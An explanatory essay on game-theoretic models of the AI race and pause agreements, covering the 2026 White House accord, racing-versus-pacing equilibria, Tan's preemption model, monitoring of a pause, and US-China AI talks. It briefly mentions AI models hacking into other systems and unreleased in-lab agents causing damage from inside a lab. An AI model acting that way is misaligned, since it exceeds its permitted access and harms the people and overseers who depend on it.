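President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in a passage that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes. They then set out four layers of controls and audits for each company:

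1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
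4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Martin, who used to help the US government negotiate national security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use the firmer "will" when they promise to meet regularly and establish safety standards. They add that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but they set no penalties and do not require companies to publish audit results.

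Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the US was sticking to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise described the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that the heads of the administration's AI task force and the companies followed up on 3 December by agreeing on deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring external auditors by the end of the month.

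The accord does not limit the labs' speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from speeding up as before, and the race does not slow down. The audits could still make the race safer if they led labs to put more effort into safety, though the accord does not require this. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. That reduction is slightly larger than one lab would achieve by giving up almost all of its capability research. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

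Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising capability research to 61% of compute, and the risk would end up at 66%. This is another case of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

The labs in Gan's model already know how dangerous their AI is, so the model leaves out another way audits could matter, by changing what labs believe about the risk. If an auditor convinced a lab that the risk was higher than it had thought, the lab would value a month of delay more and might slow down without a rule requiring it to. Labs that currently think the risk is small would have the most to learn from an audit.

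Martin's own test is whether a company can be made to lose more from safety failures than it gains by sprinting ahead. A penalty for failures would meet that test by giving a lab a reason to care about danger it now ignores. Writing the accord's four layers into law would make the audits compulsory, but each lab could still go as fast as it liked.

The promise to meet could affect the labs' speed more than the audits. Competition authorities might treat an agreement among rivals to slow their research as collusion, and Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that labs can cooperate on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not intervene. Gan argues for treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But the model contains no prices, so it cannot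 show that an exemption would leave customers unharmed.

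## When rivals slow down without an agreement

Labs in Gan's model cannot make their own restraint depend on their rivals' restraint. Yet the heads of two leading labs have described their own restraint as conditional in this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Amodei said "I would prefer that", but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took these remarks as the starting point for *Racing to Ruin*. A month later, they used the model of racing and pacing to work out when rivals would slow down without a binding agreement.

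### Profit, danger and a moving threshold

In the September model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while the safety threshold rises at the rate $g$. Full speed is 1, which means a firm gains one unit of capability per period. Both firms face the same hazard of catastrophe, which is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

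Until then, a firm with capability $A_1$ and a rival at $A_2$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}.$$

Each firm's profit rises at the rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and falls at the rate $\beta$ with its rival's progress. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to hold back.

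Fudenberg and Koh's main example sets $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$. A firm that paces moves at 0.5, the same rate as safety. For firms that start on the threshold, profit grows at the following rates.

| Firm | Rival | Growth of the firm's profit per period | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 1 | Yes |
| Paces | Paces | 0.5 | No |
| Paces | Races from behind | 0 | Not until the rival catches up |
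| Races | Paces | 1.5 | Yes |

### Three regions

The model has two cutoffs, which are easiest to derive if the hazard is constant above the threshold. Two level firms grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ when they race than when they pace. This difference is 0.5 in the example, so pacing is better for both only if the hazard is above 0.5.

A leader gives up more by pacing if its rival will race regardless. It loses $(1-g)\alpha$ of growth because the rival keeps advancing at full speed. In the example this loss is 1, so the leader prefers to race unless the hazard is above 1.

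| Hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

In the lowest region, no threat can hold the firms to a slower pace, because each firm can race and be sure of more than the value of pacing, whatever its rival does.

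The middle region is $(1-g)\beta$ wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If $\beta$ were 1.9 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would drop to 0.05 while the upper one stayed at 1. When firms gain mostly at each other's expense, they gain little by racing together, so even a slight danger can sustain pacing, though a much greater danger may not end a race that has already begun.

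In the example, the hazard actually rises with the distance above safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same. Here it is 0.9, in the middle region. With a discount rate of 3 per period, and values measured in periods of current profit, two level firms on the threshold get

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{3-0.5} = 0.4, \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{3-1+0.9} \approx 0.3448.$$

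Both firms would gain 16% by moving from racing to pacing, but neither can make that move alone. Suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 periods. The value of the slowdown to the leader depends on what happens after that.

| What the leader does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Races from the start | 0.3448 |
| Paces until caught, then both race | 0.3396 |
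| Paces until caught, then both pace | 0.3699 |

Against a rival that will race regardless, slowing down gives the leader a brief period of safety but loses it the lead, and the loss slightly outweighs the gain. If the effective hazard were 1.2, racing would be worth 0.3125 and the same slowdown about 0.322, so the leader would slow down even if its rival never did.

### What moves the boundaries

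The next table shows how strongly faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience each favour pacing, with one number in the example changed at a time.

| Change | Effective hazard | Cutoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Safety rises at 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 and 0.5 | Pacing, not universal racing |
| Discount rate of 2 instead of 3 | 1.12 | 0.5 and 1 | Pacing, not universal racing |
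| Hazard rises twice as steeply | 1.44 | 0.5 and 1 | Pacing, not universal racing |
| Hazard rises a quarter as steeply | 0.31 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing |

Faster safety progress has two opposing effects. It makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms get less far ahead of safety. It also means that firms give up less speed by pacing, because they can go faster while keeping in step with safety. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first if each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the one before.

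Even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race. In the example, everyone racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 for each unit above the threshold. As $g$ approaches 1, that limit falls only to 4. Rivals then give up almost nothing by pacing, but they also avoid little danger, because a race barely outruns safety progress.

Patience affects the cutoffs because the hazard grows as a race goes on, and a patient firm gives more weight to later dangers. If the hazard were constant above the threshold, the discount rate would not change the cutoffs.

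The example is much milder than today's AI industry. If its discount rate of 3 represents 10% a year, one period lasts 30 years. Racing firms' profits then grow by about 3% a year, and the effective hazard is also about 3% a year. By contrast, Anthropic's revenue rose 38% in two months. If racing together added 20 percentage points to the labs' yearly profit growth, labs that cared only about profit would prefer pacing only if the hazard exceeded 20% a year. This threshold depends on how much each lab gains when all of them speed up, which could be far less than one successful lab's growth. The model also assumes that profits in a joint race grow more slowly than firms discount them, so it cannot represent a long boom.

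### The threat of racing

In the middle region, a rival's quick response can keep both firms pacing, even though a firm grows fastest by racing while its rival paces. With a constant hazard of 0.9, staying in step is worth 0.4. Breaking away would be worth 0.417 if the rival kept pacing for ever, but only 0.345 if the rival saw the break and started racing at once.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple rule can sustain pacing. Both firms pace as long as both always have, and race for ever once either stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this rule works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The threat to race is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, in which neither firm wants to slow down alone. This reluctance makes a race hard to leave, but it also makes restraint stable by supporting the threat. Hidden models weaken the threat because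 they delay the response.

The pacing equilibrium allows a milder response to a misunderstanding than racing forever. The firm that has fallen behind races only until it catches up. The firm in front waits for it if the frontier is not too far above safety, and both then return to pacing.

A firm can also protect itself by pausing. The danger then depends only on its rival, which would lose its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every equilibrium if firms are impatient enough and safety moves at more than half the maximum speed.

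The best strategy for the firms is not always the safest for everyone else. With a constant hazard, if the sum of the discount rate and the hazard is less than $\alpha$, both firms can do better by taking turns racing above the threshold than by pacing. Since the firms count only their own profits, they would expose people who get none of the gains to this danger.

### Who goes first

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but nothing in the model leads them to it, because each chooses its speed based on what it expects its rival to do.

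A firm with a small lead is in the best position to start pacing. In the example, a leader that is 0.1 ahead needs to be only 17% confident that its rival will pace after drawing level, while one that is 0.2 ahead needs to be 48% confident. A leader more than 0.29 ahead would not start even if it were certain, because it would lose too much while waiting for the rival to catch up.

A firm that is level with its rival does not reduce the hazard by slowing down alone, because the hazard depends on the firm in front. If it slows down for a tenth of a period while its rival races, its later profits are 9.5% lower than if it had kept up. It can recover that loss only if the rival waits.

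In this pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its whole lead, whereas Amodei wants American labs to slow down only as far as they can while staying ahead of China. A leader that slowed down as the model describes would not preserve its position, which is what critics suspect the leading lab of trying to do.

Delay can also rule out the better outcome. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms prefer pausing to racing only if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. If they race from the threshold, they pass that point in 0.12 periods, or about 3.7 years on the conversion above. After that, both prefer to keep racing, even though they would have preferred pacing from the start.

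Public statements may help firms expect restraint from each other, as John Schulman hoped the open letter would. But they are weak evidence, because a firm that intends to race also benefits if its rival believes it will pace. A temporary legal limit might be more effective. In the middle region, firms that had paced under the law would have no reason to speed up when it expired, as long as each expected the other to keep pacing. In the lowest region, they would return to racing.

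Doubts about a rival's character can make restraint impossible. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms develop at full speed until they stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay, and fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. The outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational. In one example, where the yearly hazard would be ten times the yearly discount rate, the average delay is two years:

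| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Both race until disaster, or rational firms stop at once |
| Above about 17% | Racing for ever is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and rational firms may stop at once |

These thresholds are low because a race in the example is so dangerous. Reducing the delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped can keep both firms racing, unless the delay becomes short enough. If the chance that the rival is rational is about 8%, firms can stop together when the average delay is more than 2.3 years. Between 0.6 and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 0.6 years, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly enough to make the risk worthwhile.

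### Tan's race to deploy

Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, reached a much bleaker conclusion in December 2025, and kept it when he revised the paper as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries each decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The AGI is safe with probability $\pi$ and worth $V$. Otherwise both countries suffer ruin, at a cost of $D$ each. Deployment costs $I$, and the second country gets a share $S$ of the prize. The payoffs are

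$$\text{first: } (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{second: } S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize of 100 and deployment costs 10. There is an 80% chance of safety and a 20% chance of ruin, in which case each country loses 600. Deploying first is worth −50 on average and being second is worth −120. Both countries expect a loss, but the first expects to lose 70 less. If each country lost 1,200 from ruin, the payoffs would be −170 and −240, and the difference would still be 70. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, because the loss from ruin is the same in both payoffs and drops out of the comparison.

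With these numbers, a country would rather be first than second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad ruin would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 162.5, or 312.5 if the loss from ruin is 1,200. Tan's suicide region lies between the two thresholds and widens as ruin becomes worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race at an expected loss, but only when there are enough of them, whereas two players are enough in Tan's model.

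The idea that rivalry makes waiting less valuable is much older. A firm that can choose when to make an irreversible investment normally benefits from waiting to see how uncertain a project is. Steg and Thijssen describe how competition to be first drastically reduces that benefit. But rivalry can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that AI firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiment. This is a good reason to wait only if the waiting firm would survive a failed experiment, and in Tan's model ruin destroys both rivals.

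Tan compares being first with being second, and leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. If both countries wait, neither suffers the expected loss of 50. As in a stag hunt, each country's best choice then depends on whether it trusts the other to wait. With the numbers above, a country does better to wait if it is at least 58% confident that its rival will too. If ruin means a loss of 1,200, it needs to be only 29% confident. So once mutual waiting is possible, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier, which is the opposite of Tan's result.

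Waiting would also make AGI safer under Tan's own assumptions, because $\pi$ rises with the time spent on safety research. If five years of research had raised $\pi$ to 80%, another year and a half would raise it to almost 88%, and deploying AGI would no longer carry an expected loss.

Tan leaves out mutual waiting because his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The RAND researchers, he argues, describe an earlier stage, when countries can still choose. This fairly describes what the two models assume. But the main dispute is whether countries can still choose, and Tan's model cannot settle that because it assumes the rival will accelerate.

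### Would a small disaster slow the race?

Some people expect governments to act on AI only after a warning shot, an accident that does serious but limited harm and shows that something worse could happen. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harm AI has done so far is much smaller than the harm they are being asked to prevent.

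Tan predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself. If it persuades both countries that ruin would be worse than they had thought, $D$ rises, but this does not change either country's wish to be first. The warning shot could even speed up the race if each country considers itself the more careful one. Suppose a country believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Being first is then better by 130 instead of 70, and by 190 if ruin costs 1,200. Such a country has more reason to stop its rival from being first the more it fears a catastrophe. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. But two rivals cannot both be the safer one, so at least one would be hurrying because it had misjudged the risks.

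The prediction is weaker if an accident changes beliefs about how likely ruin is, as well as how bad it would be. If $\pi$ fell from 80% to 50%, the prize needed to make being first worthwhile would rise from 12.5 to 20. The countries in the example would still race, because their prize is 100, but they might not race for a less valuable one. If mutual waiting is possible, a warning shot that raises $D$ from 600 to 1,200 also halves the trust needed for restraint.

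The cyberattacks that Amodei cited when he called for a slowdown suggest how much a small incident can do. Their known effects on speed are modest, mainly Anthropic's delay in training and its internal speed limit, and they did not persuade President Trump, whose support a wider slowdown would need. This is roughly what Tan would expect, but the attacks caused far less damage than the accidents people usually mean by "warning shots".

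Tan thinks a warning shot would work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require a deposit from each developer, who would lose it by deploying an AGI without independent safety certification. To align the two countries' interests, the deposit would have to be $2D$, which is 1,200 in the example, where the prize is worth 100. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a true catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage haste. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize, in which case the second country would have to receive 48% of it in the example.

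### Why the two models disagree

The two models reach opposite conclusions because they differ in what happens when one player waits or breaks away. Both include shared ruin, so it cannot explain the difference.

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| If one player holds back | The rival sees it and may hold back too | The rival deploys |
| If one player breaks away | The rival can race in response | The game is over |
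| The player behind | Keeps earning, but less | Gets almost nothing |
| Effect of the leader's restraint | Lowers the danger for both | Leaves the danger unchanged |

The second row matters most. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan's general-audience version of the argument, says the winner's advantage is so large that the loser never gets a chance to respond. It therefore calls relying on deterrence a "comforting delusion".

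Adding even a small chance of such a victory to Fudenberg and Koh's example can make pacing collapse. Suppose a firm that breaks away from pacing might win outright, and that winning would be worth 1, or two and a half times the value of pacing. If the firm does not win, its rival responds and both race. Pacing then collapses once the chance of outright victory exceeds about 8%.

A lab competing for customers seems unlikely to win outright with one new model. Several labs have taken the lead in turn, and those behind still earn billions. Tan's assumptions fit better if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that the first rival to reach some level can stop the others from reaching it. The same rivals might therefore be able to slow down for years but become unable to near the end. If they see that coming, the threat of future racing deters them less from the start, because the race will come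 whether or not they slow down now.

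## Monitoring an agreement to pause while compute keeps growing

A country's threat to resume racing deters a rival only if the country can see the rival racing ahead while there is still time to respond. Two countries that doubt they could do this can sign an agreement to pause, with paid inspectors to check that both keep it.

In Gan's calibration, the leader can safely pause alone for 12 months, but a joint pause can last longer. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of a global catastrophe is 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. It falls to 7% if both pause for 24 months and to 2.3% if both pause for 36. These figures again assume that the danger ends when one country finishes. If the danger continues after that, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

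During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could cheat by secretly continuing to improve its AI's capabilities. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when monitoring is strong enough to deter cheating but not so burdensome that either country would rather have no agreement.

### Deterrence and cost

Each country's payoffs, before it pays for monitoring, are:

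| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one pulls ahead and takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth $0.9 \times 3 - 0.2 = 2.5$, and a successful secret advance is worth $0.8 \times 5 - 0.8 = 3.2$. Gan calls these values illustrative, and they are not based on data.

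Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time restarts its own programme. It has good reason to do so, because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. The cheat then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If $p$ is the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay when

$$3.2(1-p) + 1.0p \leq 2.5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \geq \frac{0.7}{2.2} \approx 32\%.$$

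Monitoring can deter a country from cheating even if it would probably fail to detect it. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The chance of detection needed to deter a country also depends on how much that country wants control, which its rival can only guess. If control were worth 5 instead of 4, the chance would need to be 39%.

The next step is to turn this chance into an amount of monitoring. Suppose that inspectors discover an ongoing secret advance at an average rate of $m$ times per month, and that a country has a response window of $w$ months before its rival's advance becomes decisive. The chance of a discovery within the window is $1 - e^{-mw}$, which reaches 32% when

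$$m \geq \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring costs each country $27m$. A country agrees to pay only if the pause is still worth at least as much as a race:

$$2.5 - 27m \geq 1.0, \quad\text{so}\quad m \leq 0.0556.$$

Both conditions can hold only if $0.383/w$ is no larger than 0.0556, which means that the response window must be at least 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the agreement passes. It needs a detection rate of 0.032 per month, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover an advance. Monitoring at this rate lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64.

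A government might refuse to rely on a 32% chance and insist on 90%. Monitoring would then cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. The price of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% before both countries would agree to the 90% requirement.

Passing both tests doesn't guarantee a pause, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with monitoring. Each country must also expect the other to comply.

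### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, to serve customers and do safety research. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute to cheat with. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of the follower's own research every year.

The window shrinks more slowly than that because the follower also learns from the leader by diffusion, which does not speed up with compute. For a six-month lead, the simple catch-up formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months, which falls to 8.2 months if the follower's own research doubles in speed and to 5.1 if it quadruples. Gan's full model gives slightly longer times.

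| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to discovery needed to deter (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause gains over a race, which is worth 1.0.

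The gap in capability stays the same throughout the pause, so a government that watched only the gap would not notice the problem. Monitoring can also become too slow even if it gets no worse. Inspectors who always take ten months to discover cheating are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

A pause of less than 12 months avoids part of the problem, because a follower that breaks the agreement at the start cannot catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. But renewing the pause helps less each time. After a year of compliance, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, so the next pause would have to be shorter than that to offer the same protection.

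In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep it at 12 months. Gan does not simulate such a limit. It would also hold back commercial services and safety research, which use the same chips.

### What moves the date

| Change | Response window needed (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
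| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |

*The planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart comes before a cheating follower could catch up.*

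Cheaper monitoring helps because both countries will then pay for more of it. Matched safety research makes the pause itself less risky. In the baseline, the follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to the leader's pace, a 36-month pause becomes about a third less risky. Gan applies that reduction to the 10% risk of a mutual pause, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain from cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring.

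Inspectors would have to check the safety research too. The agreement still lasts longer than in the baseline if these checks add less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

The date until which the pause could hold depends heavily on how the follower makes progress. In the baseline, 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If that share were 61%, the pause could hold only until month 8, and if it were 41%, until month 2.5. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months, so at the baseline cost no agreement could start.

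Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If compute growth shortens that window as well, the pause may hold only until month 12.4.

The payoffs are based on much milder risks than those in Gan's simulations of the takeoff period. With the simulated risks, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join that race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months, when safety research has made a race more survivable. The pause can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

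If the full-speed risk for one country is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain less by pausing. The agreement then fails almost immediately at the baseline cost of monitoring. Month 18.9 is therefore a poor guide to how long a real treaty could last. The finding that the response window shrinks while the visible gap stays constant is much more robust.

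The agreement needs this much monitoring only if a follower that advances in secret could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage, for example by attacking the leader's AI programme. Gan assumes that a leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it, but in the simulation, a leader that waited through the whole 36-month pause would still finish the takeoff period first.

### When labs hide their best models

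Two labs that slow down without a treaty face a similar problem, because each sees only the models the other releases. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, creates no danger and stays hidden from the rival. A lab that breaks away from pacing can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it builds in that time.

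If the hazard is in the low region, where only racing is an equilibrium, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. If it is in the high region, pacing can survive any lag. In between, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. Applying their formula to the earlier example, with a hazard that is constant above the safety threshold, gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds (periods) |
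|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | No limit |

The example is too slow to represent AI, since one of its periods could last 30 years. If everything, including the discounting, happened ten times as fast, the longest lag would be about three months at a hazard of 0.6 and 22 months at 0.9. Labs that see only moderate danger would have to reveal their progress quickly, while labs that see greater danger could tolerate much more secrecy.

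Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This is close to the first step in Amodei's proposal. But an evaluator who only checks whether a lab keeps its safety commitments would not shorten the lag, because that requires the rival to learn how capable the hidden models are.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is also too optimistic. Labs already use unreleased AI agents in their own research. An agent could cause damage from inside a lab, so the lag would hide danger as well as progress.

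### What inspectors could detect and what they could expose

Gan's example of a verified pause comes from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training runs take place only in audited clusters, and both countries make their research transparent.

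Gan leaves open how well such measures would work. The US and China have no inspections of this kind, so no record exists for estimating $m$. In their July 2026 open letter, lab employees were still asking governments to help build the tools.

Counting chips is probably easier than telling what they are doing, since a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. During the pause, the chips would still serve customers and run safety research, so an inspector would have to distinguish both from forbidden capabilities work.

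The forbidden research could also need little compute. At the start of Gan's pause, the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's would be with 0.86% of the leader's compute. If both used chips equally well, inspectors who overlooked a stock of chips 1% as large as the leader's could miss the whole programme. Most of the follower's other progress comes from copying the leader, which takes no compute in the model. Better security at the leader's labs could therefore prevent cheating that chip inspections would miss.

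In Gan's favour, deterrence at first works even if inspectors take an average of 31 months to discover an advance. By month 18.9, however, that average has to fall to 18 months. Inspectors would need to get steadily faster at discovering advances while the number of chips they had to account for doubled every six months.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to prove compliance can also threaten the security of the country being inspected. If so, two countries may reject an agreement that would benefit both because the inspections needed to verify it would reveal too much.

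Gan's monitoring cost of 27 per unit covers only resources and leaves out the security risk of being inspected. At the start of the pause, each country would accept a total monitoring cost of up to 47 per unit, so the agreement fails on the first day if the security risk adds more than about three quarters of the resource cost.

In AI, the danger could take at least two forms. An inspector who reads training records may learn how the leader's methods work, which would speed up diffusion. In the six-month example, 50% faster diffusion cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 9.7, so an inspection meant to protect the response window could shorten it. Inspectors would also learn where a country's most important data centres are and how they operate, which would help an attacker.

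Monitoring that reported only how chips were used, without revealing the models or methods, would reduce the first danger. But it would make matched safety research harder to verify, because chip use alone cannot show whether research makes AI safer or more capable.

### Threats of sabotage

A country could also enforce restraint by threatening to attack a rival's AI programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centres might sustain cooperation between the US and China.

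Sabotage is tempting because, under Gan's payoffs, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating if sabotage cut a discovered cheat's payoff from 1.0 to 0. The response window could then shrink to 4.4 months, and the pause could hold until about month 31.

However, the threat of sabotage has to be credible. A country that discovers cheating can restart its own programme and get 1.0. If it expects retaliation for sabotage to leave it with less than that, it will restart instead, and the threat does nothing more to deter cheating. A rival with nuclear weapons might well retaliate that severely for an attack on its data centres.

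Sabotage also requires detection, since a country must find a secret project before attacking it. Attacking in response to a false alarm would be much more dangerous than restarting research in response to one. A country that fears attack also has a reason to hide and disperse its data centres, which would make inspections harder.

Nor would sabotage necessarily be reserved for cheats. In Root's single-round game, both countries resort to it without any agreement to enforce.

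### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Xinhua confirmed both in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and said the next round would take place in November.

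Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements by mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

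Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that it would also cover methods for testing advanced models. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump spoke against global regulation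 of AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Press coverage does not make clear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place.

These arrangements are far from the agreement in Gan's model:

| What Gan's agreement requires | What the US and China have announced |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop capability research | No commitment to slow down |
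| Monitoring that can discover a secret advance | A channel for alerts about serious incidents |
| Matched safety research that inspectors can verify | An exchange of testing methods |

The incident channel would not reveal a secret advance, because a cheating country would not report itself, but it could still be useful alongside real monitoring. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but real ones would. If each month brought a 2% chance of a false alarm that ended the agreement, a 36-month pause would have less than an even chance of lasting. The channel might prevent some of these failures by letting the accused country explain itself quickly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts valued the September summit for setting up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

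The exchange of testing methods might one day lead to shared safety research, but neither country has yet promised to do any particular amount of it, so inspectors would have nothing to check.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reported that analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips as a threat to the détente.

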